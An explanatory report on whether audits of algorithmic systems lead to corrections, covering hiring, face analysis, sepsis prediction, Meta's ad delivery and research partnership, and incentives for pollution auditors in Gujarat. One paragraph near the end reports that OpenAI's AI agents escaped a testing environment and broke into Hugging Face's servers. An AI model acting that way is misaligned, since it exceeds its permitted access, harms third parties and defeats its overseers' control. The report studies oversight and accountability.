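The auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule itself or to test combinations of race and sex. They also didn't examine whether the games measured anything relevant to the job, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. This gap is serious because even a lottery could satisfy the four-fifths rule. The auditors acknowledged that the link between the games and job performance was an open question and urged the company to publish its validation studies. Another hiring company, HireVue, had commissioned a separate review of validity from organisational psychologists, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

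Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* criticizes the pymetrics audit for not disclosing bias statistics for the finished models. It still considers the audit much more thorough than the bias audit HireVue commissioned.

The audit also left out pymetrics's own checks on real applicants, and later evidence suggests that this omission mattered too. The auditors tested the models on a reference group of earlier players and warned that this group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. They relied on pymetrics's checks to catch any resulting problems.

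Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined those real applicants. pymetrics gave them data on about 4 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the research. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and an earlier analysis by the company had also found no problem.

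But pooling can hide disparities. If a program recommends 60% of men and 40% of women for one job, and the reverse for another job with the same number of applicants, it fails the rule for each job but passes on the combined figures. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They found a significant disparity against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%). Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants had been recommended at the rate of the most successful racial group, another 11,513 of these applications would have passed the screen.

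The 2020 audit may still have been right about the code. A model can pass on a reference group and fail on actual applicants, and the seven projects the auditors saw may not include any of the 82 positions. But applicants could infer less from the audit's "pass" than they might have assumed. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance, though they cite earlier critics who doubted it.

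Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*), so it is unknown whether the company has corrected the affected models.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Where the pressure came from | Alternative considered | What changed | Evidence of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
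| Tax audits | Academic researchers, then Congress | Selecting returns by total underreported tax, in simulation | Plans for fewer mail audits and a different selection process | The agency's announcements |
| Twitter | Users | Giving users more control | Phone apps stopped cropping standard photos | Visible to every user |
| Upstart | Campaign groups and senators | A fairer model with slightly lower measured accuracy | Testing procedures and the use of college data | The monitor's report, partly based on Upstart's word |
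| pymetrics | The company asked for the audit | Other ways of filling gaps in the data | Nothing reported | None |

In every case, inside access helped the reviewers learn something outsiders would have struggled to establish, such as the effect of the IRS's choice of target. But none of the reviewers could compel a change. In the three cases where something changed, the developer was facing public criticism. pymetrics wasn't under comparable pressure during its 2020 audit, but its result was also favourable, so it had less to correct.

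The cost of the remedy probably mattered too. Twitter could show whole photos at little expense, whereas Upstart believed the monitor's standard would make its models less attractive to investors. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of pressure, cost and the severity of the fault.

The public insider reviews are also an unusual selection, because developers largely control which ones are released. A favourable audit is useful in marketing, and pymetrics' co-founder Frida Polli cited the company's audit in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*. According to Brookings, HireVue put its bias audit behind a nondisclosure agreement and misrepresented it in a press release.

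Secrecy can also hide successful corrections. According to Brookings, Amazon found that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of this only when a Reuters journalist reported it a few years later. When a company keeps a fault secret, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the fault or did nothing. The published cases therefore can't show how often insider reviews lead to corrections, and it isn't clear whether they make corrections look more or less common than they are.

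Publishing unfavorable findings may also make other developers less willing to open their systems to review. Lichtenberg reports that the 2026 hiring study's researchers acknowledged this risk. Relman Colfax suspected that many other companies would have refused to share what Upstart did, so the developers in the public record are probably more open to scrutiny than most.

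## When have outside audits led to a correction?

The clearest case comes from face analysis, where outsiders audited three companies' products, published the results and tested the products again the next year. The second round also covered products from two companies that the first had not named, which gives some idea of whether the three companies' products would have improved without the audit. None of the insider reviews of the IRS, Twitter, Upstart and pymetrics included a re-audit.

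### Face analysis before and after

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face in a photograph as male or female. Software developers could send in a photo and get back a label. The auditors used the services in the same way, with black-box access and no help from the companies.

Existing test sets showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so a good result on them could hide failures on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the auditors split into lighter and darker halves.

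Microsoft's service mislabelled 6.3% of all the faces, Face++'s 10.0% and IBM's 12.1%. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. None of the services mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Differences in the photographs could have explained some of this, because portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. So the auditors looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's service mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and making no other mistakes.

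In December 2017 the auditors sent their paper to the three companies with the names removed. The New York Times reported the results in February 2018 and named the companies. Security researchers follow a similar procedure when they find a software flaw. It gives the company time to prepare a fix, but the public learns of the flaw even if it remains unfixed.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. It added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to the police, and a smaller company called Kairos.

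| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions by then. IBM took 66 days and the other two about 190.

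### Did the audit cause the improvement?

In August 2018, the results for Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, looked more like those of the named companies a year earlier. If general progress in the field fully explained the named companies' improvement, Amazon and Kairos should also have had low error rates by then. A before-and-after comparison of the named companies alone would make it hard to separate the audit's effect from general progress, because those companies might have been about to release better versions anyway.

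Ideally, the auditors would have compared how much each group of companies improved:

$$\text{effect of naming} = (\text{named}_{2017} - \text{named}_{2018}) - (\text{unnamed}_{2017} - \text{unnamed}_{2018})$$

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so one of the four numbers is missing. Both companies could have improved as fast as Microsoft and Face++, but only if they had started out much worse. To match Microsoft's improvement of 19 percentage points, Amazon would have needed an error rate of about 51% in 2017, slightly worse than guessing at random. To match Face++'s, it would have needed about 62%. Kairos would have needed about 42% to match Microsoft, which is less implausible but still worse than any rate the first audit found.

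Other explanations are harder to exclude. The comparison covered only five companies, which differed in size, customers and attention to the problem. Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The auditors had not shared the portraits with any company, but their paper explained how to rebuild the collection. A company could have tuned its software to similar photos without improving it as much on others.

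IBM and Microsoft also both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is some direct evidence that the audit influenced them. It probably at least sped up the correction, though we can't tell from the data by how much.

The re-audit also found a higher error rate than IBM had reported for its new version. IBM had tested that version on a replica of the portrait collection and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the labels its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every label.

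The auditors couldn't see how the companies had made their improvements. The companies attributed them to more varied training data but gave few details. IBM also built a new dataset in response to the faults the audit had found, using photos from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. An external audit may show that a developer has reduced a disparity without revealing that the remedy caused a different harm.

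Correcting one function doesn't correct the others. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST studied 189 face-recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm.

In June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until Congress passed a law on it. Campaigners had been citing the audits for some time, but the protests make it difficult to judge how much the audits contributed to these decisions.

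### A warning system that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health-software company Epic released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had begun using the model, noted that nobody had yet published an independent validation, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

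In June 2021, the Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. Like Obermeyer and colleagues, they worked with a customer's data, including the model's scores and patients' medical records.

They measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. This means that, given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

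According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still produced alerts for 18% of all stays, or about 6,900, and only 843 of those, roughly one in eight, involved sepsis.

Epic's figure differed from Michigan's partly because the two disagreed about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, a definition he considered imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The auditors' main objection was to the target label, as it was with the hospital program that predicted cost.

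The model's inputs may have made it look more useful than it was. It used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. The risk score could rise after a doctor had acted, and the model would get credit for a warning the doctor didn't need. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a 2024 study that fits this explanation. The model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they used earlier data alone.

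Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It said customers could adjust the model to their own practice, and later said the study didn't reflect how the updated model performed.

### The redesigned model

Epic released that version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new model is trained on each hospital's own patients. Its target label is now Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that doctors from leading health-care organisations had helped it choose this definition.

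Epic changed the label that the Michigan researchers had criticised within a year and a half of their study. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, two years before Epic released the first model, so the definition was not new. The timing suggests that outside criticism played a part, but the evidence is weaker than for face analysis because there is no comparable company that escaped criticism. Epic may also have had other reasons for the redesign.

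The evidence that the new model is more accurate is much stronger. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Hospital staff received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

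Because staff saw only the new version's alerts, the comparison may slightly favour it. The researchers identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could look correct because it had prompted those orders. But the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. Every site had also tuned the new model to its own past patients, so Wong and colleagues couldn't say how well it works without tuning.

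Most of the new model's alerts are still false. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. To catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The study wasn't designed to show whether the new model saves lives.

The correction also spread slowly. In August 2025, almost three years after the release, 95 health-care organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the old one. Epic's customers had to switch to the new model themselves, whereas a company that runs its software as an online service can update it for all its customers at once. Customers that followed the four sites' example also had to tune the new model locally.

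Some hospitals may have had little reason to hurry. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. A hospital can't tell from Michigan's result where in that range the model would score on its own patients, so it needs to test the model on them.

### Meta's housing advertisements

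Meta changed its advertising system under a settlement with the US Department of Justice. Advertisers on its platforms choose an audience, and Meta's delivery system then decides which members of it see each advertisement. A housing advertisement may therefore reach mostly one group even if the landlord chose a balanced audience.

Journalists were among the outsiders who investigated discrimination in this system. The Markup, a US news outlet, collected data from volunteers to see which advertisements Facebook showed them. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) credits audits by The Markup and another outlet, ProPublica, with inspiring government action that included the 2022 settlement between Meta and the department.

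The Justice Department's settlement with Meta required the company to stop using one of Facebook's audience-selection tools for housing advertisements. Meta also introduced a Variance Reduction System, which aims to make the people who see a housing advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it. The consulting firm Guidehouse became the outside reviewer. The Justice Department could make changes a condition of settling, whereas Upstart's monitor could only recommend changes to a lending model.

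*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the terms of the settlement and the system Meta built. One problem with the terms is that they count an advertisement's views, not the people who see it. If women and men each account for 500 of 1,000 views, the split looks even, but the advertisement may have reached 500 women once each and 100 men five times each.

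Another problem is that Meta may close a gap by reducing access. If an advertisement reached 600 white users and 400 Black users from an evenly divided audience, Meta could remove the disparity by showing it to 400 of each, but no additional Black user would see it. The terms also let Meta apply the new system only to small advertisers, so large landlords' advertisements could remain as skewed as before.

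The researchers then tested the system with real advertisements. It reduced the disparities it was designed to reduce but raised the cost of reaching each person. If the cost rose from 10 cents to 12.5 cents, for example, a landlord with $100 to spend would reach 800 people instead of 1,000. The researchers also tested their own approach, which reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less. They concluded that the extra cost of Meta's system was avoidable.

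Outsiders can rarely test both a developer's fix and an alternative on a working product. They could do so here because advertisers have ordinary access to the platform.

The researchers didn't need inside access to criticize the terms. An appointed reviewer checks whether a company has met the agreed standard. If that standard counts views, a company can comply even when its advertisements reach far fewer people in one group. Uninvited auditors haven't accepted the standard, so they can question whether it measures the right thing. The auditors of pymetrics had agreed not to question whether the four-fifths rule was the right measure.

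### How often do audits have consequences?

These three cases are well known partly because something changed. Birhane and colleagues looked more broadly, collecting 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences and related publications between 2018 and 2022. They also looked at selected auditors outside universities, including news outlets, campaign groups, law firms, government bodies and consultancies.

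Most of the academic work examined particular products, models or algorithms. Other papers audited datasets, studied the wider setting in which people use a system, or discussed auditing itself. The consequences of the academic audits were often unclear, and the papers rarely demanded specific changes. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, only 14% of the abstracts contained the word "accountability", while 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias".

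The researchers judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. In one of their examples, journalists investigated an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants, and officials then abolished it. The comparison may be unfair to academics, because the researchers sampled academic audits broadly but took the journalism from ProPublica and The Markup, which they chose for their prominence.

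The effects of academic audits can also take years to appear. The review's search left out general science journals, including *Science*, which published the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The review doesn't count how many of the 341 studies led to a change.

Birhane and colleagues put more weight on choices such as the audit's target and scope and how the auditors communicate their findings than on the type of auditor. They argue that audits have more impact when auditors name a target and make specific demands. Gender Shades named three companies and identified a failing that each could measure and fix. After a narrow audit, though, a company may correct what the auditors measured and leave related faults alone.

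Audits of public datasets have sometimes had quick results. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train image-recognition models, withdrew it after an audit. Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces after an investigation by the Financial Times. Withdrawing a dataset is much simpler than repairing a product, although it doesn't change models already trained on the data.

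### How outside findings produce change

Publicity puts direct pressure on the developer. A company may fix a fault to protect its reputation, and when an audit names several competitors, none of them wants to be the last to respond. Publicity can work quickly and requires no legal powers, but the company may fight the criticism instead, as Amazon did when it attacked Raji and Buolamwini's methods after their results became public.

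Customers can switch products, demand a new version or stop using a system. They have the strongest reason to act when the fault also hurts them, as false sepsis alerts hurt a busy hospital. An employer, by contrast, may never notice the good applicants that a biased hiring program turned away. Customers also need to hear about the fault, and Pew Charitable Trusts points out that hospitals have no duty to report centrally when faulty AI causes inadequate patient care, so other hospitals may not learn of it.

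Courts can order an organisation to stop using a harmful system, though this doesn't necessarily lead anyone to build a better one. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the Home Office abandoned an algorithm for sorting visa applications in 2020 after the campaigning law firm Foxglove took legal action. Foxglove has also forced the British government to disclose secret contracts with companies, so litigation can give outsiders some of the access they usually lack.

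Regulators can investigate, impose fines and negotiate changes. The UK's data-protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. A complaint from outsiders may also lead a company to change its practices. HireVue had commissioned an audit of its hiring tools, but according to Birhane and colleagues, it did not announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces until after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Not every public body has a regulator's powers; NIST can test products and publish guidance, but it can't compel companies to follow it.

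A single audit can lead to several of these. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a US senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies.

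## Do pay, contracts and closeness bias what auditors report?

An audit can lead to a correction only if the auditors report what they find, and those with inside access may have reasons not to. The audited company may be paying them, and they may want it to hire them again or keep giving them access. They may also grow close to the people whose work they judge. The company may control whether the report is published and, if the auditors are employees, whether they keep their jobs. These pressures often occur together, so it's hard to tell how much each one matters. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

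### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, a plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

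The old system had rules against dishonesty. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees per audit (then about $480), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors probably did not take all the required measurements.

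The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

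Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants that were still under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The old system's auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded it, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

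Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new system had changed their incentives. The improvement therefore didn't depend on more honest firms joining the new system.

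About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research network the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Plants had good reason to respond to accurate reports because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of sampled plants in the year before the experiment.

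The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of wanting repeat business, because all the changes were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without checks, an auditor could have taken a higher fee and kept inventing readings. Checks alone might have done little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business.

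Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed. This suggests that payment by the client may be less of a problem when the client can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee, though J-PAL gives no results for the statewide scheme.

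### What would carry over to software

A regulator could use each part of the Gujarat system for algorithmic audits, but some parts would be harder to apply.

| Feature | Version for software | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator assigns auditors from an approved list | Few auditors may be qualified, and each has to learn an unfamiliar system |
| Central payment | Developers pay into a shared fund | The cost of an audit varies widely between systems |
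| Repeat checks | Another team reruns some of the tests | The developer has to preserve the version that the first team tested |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more if the second team gets the same results | Many findings depend on judgement |

Repeat checks may work better for software than for pollution. A plant's emissions can change between two visits, whereas a second team can run the same tests on a saved copy of a model. Language models often give different answers to the same test, but both teams can run each test many times and compare the averages.

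Even infrequent checks can deter an auditor who cheats often. If each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An auditor who works for only one or two AI companies faces a much smaller risk, so a regulator would have to check a larger share of the work.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This would be difficult at a chemical plant, but researchers already plant faults in language models to test auditing methods. A regulator could include a few models with planted faults in auditors' normal work to test whether they can find the faults and whether they report them. The auditors must not be able to tell which models the regulator has altered.

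Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer to algorithmic audits. Two teams can agree on how many milligrams of dust came out of a chimney, but Upstart and its monitor disagreed about whether a fairer lending model was accurate enough, even though they had the same test results. If auditors earn more when a second team agrees with them, they may prefer routine findings to important ones that require judgement.

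The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants that broke the law, whereas the developer of a biased hiring program may face no comparable penalty. More honest audits might then give people more accurate information about the program without leading the developer to change it.

### Repeat business and familiarity

Other industries provide some evidence on repeat business. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Another study they cite found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. Both teams worked for the same agency, so who paid it can't fully explain the difference.

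Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), summarizing their 2016 study *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, report on nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers to international brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when someone on the audit team had visited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

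*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) argues that these results support rotating auditors and not letting suppliers pay them. The evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned auditors or payment at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. Returning auditors might also find fewer violations because the factory has fixed some of the problems they found last time.

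Rotating auditors may also not be enough by itself. Gujarat's old system required plants to change auditors after three years, but each plant chose the replacement. Audit firms that wanted the work still had a reason to be lenient, even if they had never met the plant's managers.

Inspectors can be close to a company without depending on it financially. On-site inspectors in banking and nuclear power may see the same managers for months and come to share the managers' view of what is normal. But if they work for a public regulator, the bank or power company can't replace them with someone friendlier, so they have less reason to go easy on it to win repeat business. Rotating inspectors addresses the remaining problem of familiarity.

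Being on site also has advantages. Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when their auditors would come, even under the new system, so they could run their pollution controls for the visit. An inspector who is always there is harder to prepare for, and is more likely to know which records exist and whom to ask. Evidence from supply chains suggests that factories improve more when buyers take a cooperative approach to monitoring, and that this approach makes well-trained auditors more effective. An auditor who finds fewer faults could still do more good than a stricter outsider if more of those faults get fixed.

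For software, a reasonable compromise might be to keep some auditors long enough to understand the company and have others repeat part of their work. The factory study also suggests investing in training, since poorly trained auditors may miss faults even when nothing discourages them from reporting what they see.

### Independence by permission at Meta

Researchers who take no money from a company may still depend on it for access. In 2020 Meta began a partnership with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US election. The experiments changed what consenting users saw and measured the effects on their political attitudes and behaviour. The teams planned 17 papers and published the first four in the summer of 2023.

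Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the external researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that the company hadn't paid them. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, served as an independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and had access to emails, drafts and the project's governing documents.

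In an interview (Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*), Wagner said he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, and thought the academics couldn't have done them any other way. The academics controlled the research design and how the papers interpreted the results. But Wagner called this "independence by permission" and didn't think the project should be a model for others.

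Meta funded the research, but none of the money went to the academics. They had also declined to become temporary employees, which protected their independence but left them without the access to users' raw data that employment would have given them. They could still check the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

Meta could reject research on legal or privacy grounds. It also refused to let the academics design new features that might reduce polarisation. They could compare existing options, such as the usual feed and a chronological one, but couldn't test whether a better feed was possible. A company can therefore influence what people learn from a study by limiting the study's questions, even if it doesn't alter the results.

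The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who followed whom and thought Meta had refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, because another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. He saw no sign that Meta's researchers held back on questions of method.

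Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platforms, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. Headlines about the first papers then suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Wagner noted an innocent explanation for the order: these papers were the quickest to finish. The academics also had a reason to agree, because leading journals favour experiments that can establish causes. A broader paper on how information spreads on Facebook had to wait, although its lead author was a junior academic who needed it for tenure.

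The academics resisted some of Meta's influence. They had their own publicity team and refused to coordinate with Meta's. They objected when Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, and Meta held it back. The journal *Science* later disputed Clegg's interpretation of the results, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

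One of the four papers compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It found that the usual feed had a 40.9% lower share of content from untrustworthy sources. Readers could take this as evidence that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation.

But the usual feed changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes around the election, which the study's paper hadn't reported. The changes were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, at a time when many people feared false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues estimated from another Meta dataset that such sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March 2021.

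A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, which puts the usual feed at 59.1. Suppose the emergency changes cut the usual feed's figure by 24% from 3 November onwards, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the average would have been

$$\frac{59.1}{1 - 0.24 \times \frac{51}{91}} \approx 68$$

The usual feed would then have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. This assumes that the changes didn't affect the chronological feed and that the two datasets are comparable, although they measured slightly different things. The experiment counted all posts by users whom others had reported at least twice for spreading misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news outlets with poor accuracy ratings. They also acknowledged that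 a surge in election misinformation might have affected their estimate.

The original researchers stood by their conclusions. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the feed Facebook used at the time, and agreed that readers shouldn't apply the results to other periods. They had also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

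Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the research team hadn't discussed them widely. Meta had an obvious public reason for the changes, and none of this shows that it made them to influence the study. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. An auditor's agreement with a developer should therefore require a record of every relevant change to the system during the audit.

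Researchers may sometimes be able to avoid this dependence. One experiment reordered hostile political posts in people's feeds without the platform's cooperation. Joshua Tucker, who had co-led the academic side of the Meta project, and Jenny Allen commented on the experiment in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). They describe the usual need for a platform's collaboration as a major problem, because platforms rarely agree to it.

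### Employees who criticise their employer

An employee has more to lose than an outside researcher, because the company controls the employee's job as well as their access. Raji and colleagues cite Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021 as an example of the conflict of interest in internal audits. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team, and both had helped write SMACTR, the framework for internal audits.

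Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute with Google, which wanted her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper had overlooked relevant research. Two months later, Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's firing. Raji and colleagues emphasise that the technology the paper criticised later became central to Google's product plans.

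A 2026 dispute at OpenAI concerned cooperation with outside auditors more directly. In July, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact.

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said an internal investigation had confirmed violations of its policies (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It said it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

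Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the METR investigation during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to revoke it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking information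 about one of OpenAI's models to a news outlet.

OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also denied having abandoned its safety commitments (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier dismissed two other researchers whom it accused of leaking confidential information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*).

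The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which documents or messages were at issue, and the letter is the researchers' own defence. A company that lets auditors in needs rules about confidential information, and some employees will break them.

The dismissals could make audits less informative even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Auditors inside a company learn much of what they know from its staff. Employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs may avoid telling auditors anything that isn't clearly permitted. The auditors could then report honestly and still miss something important. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff, especially if they specified who could approve a disclosure and how quickly.

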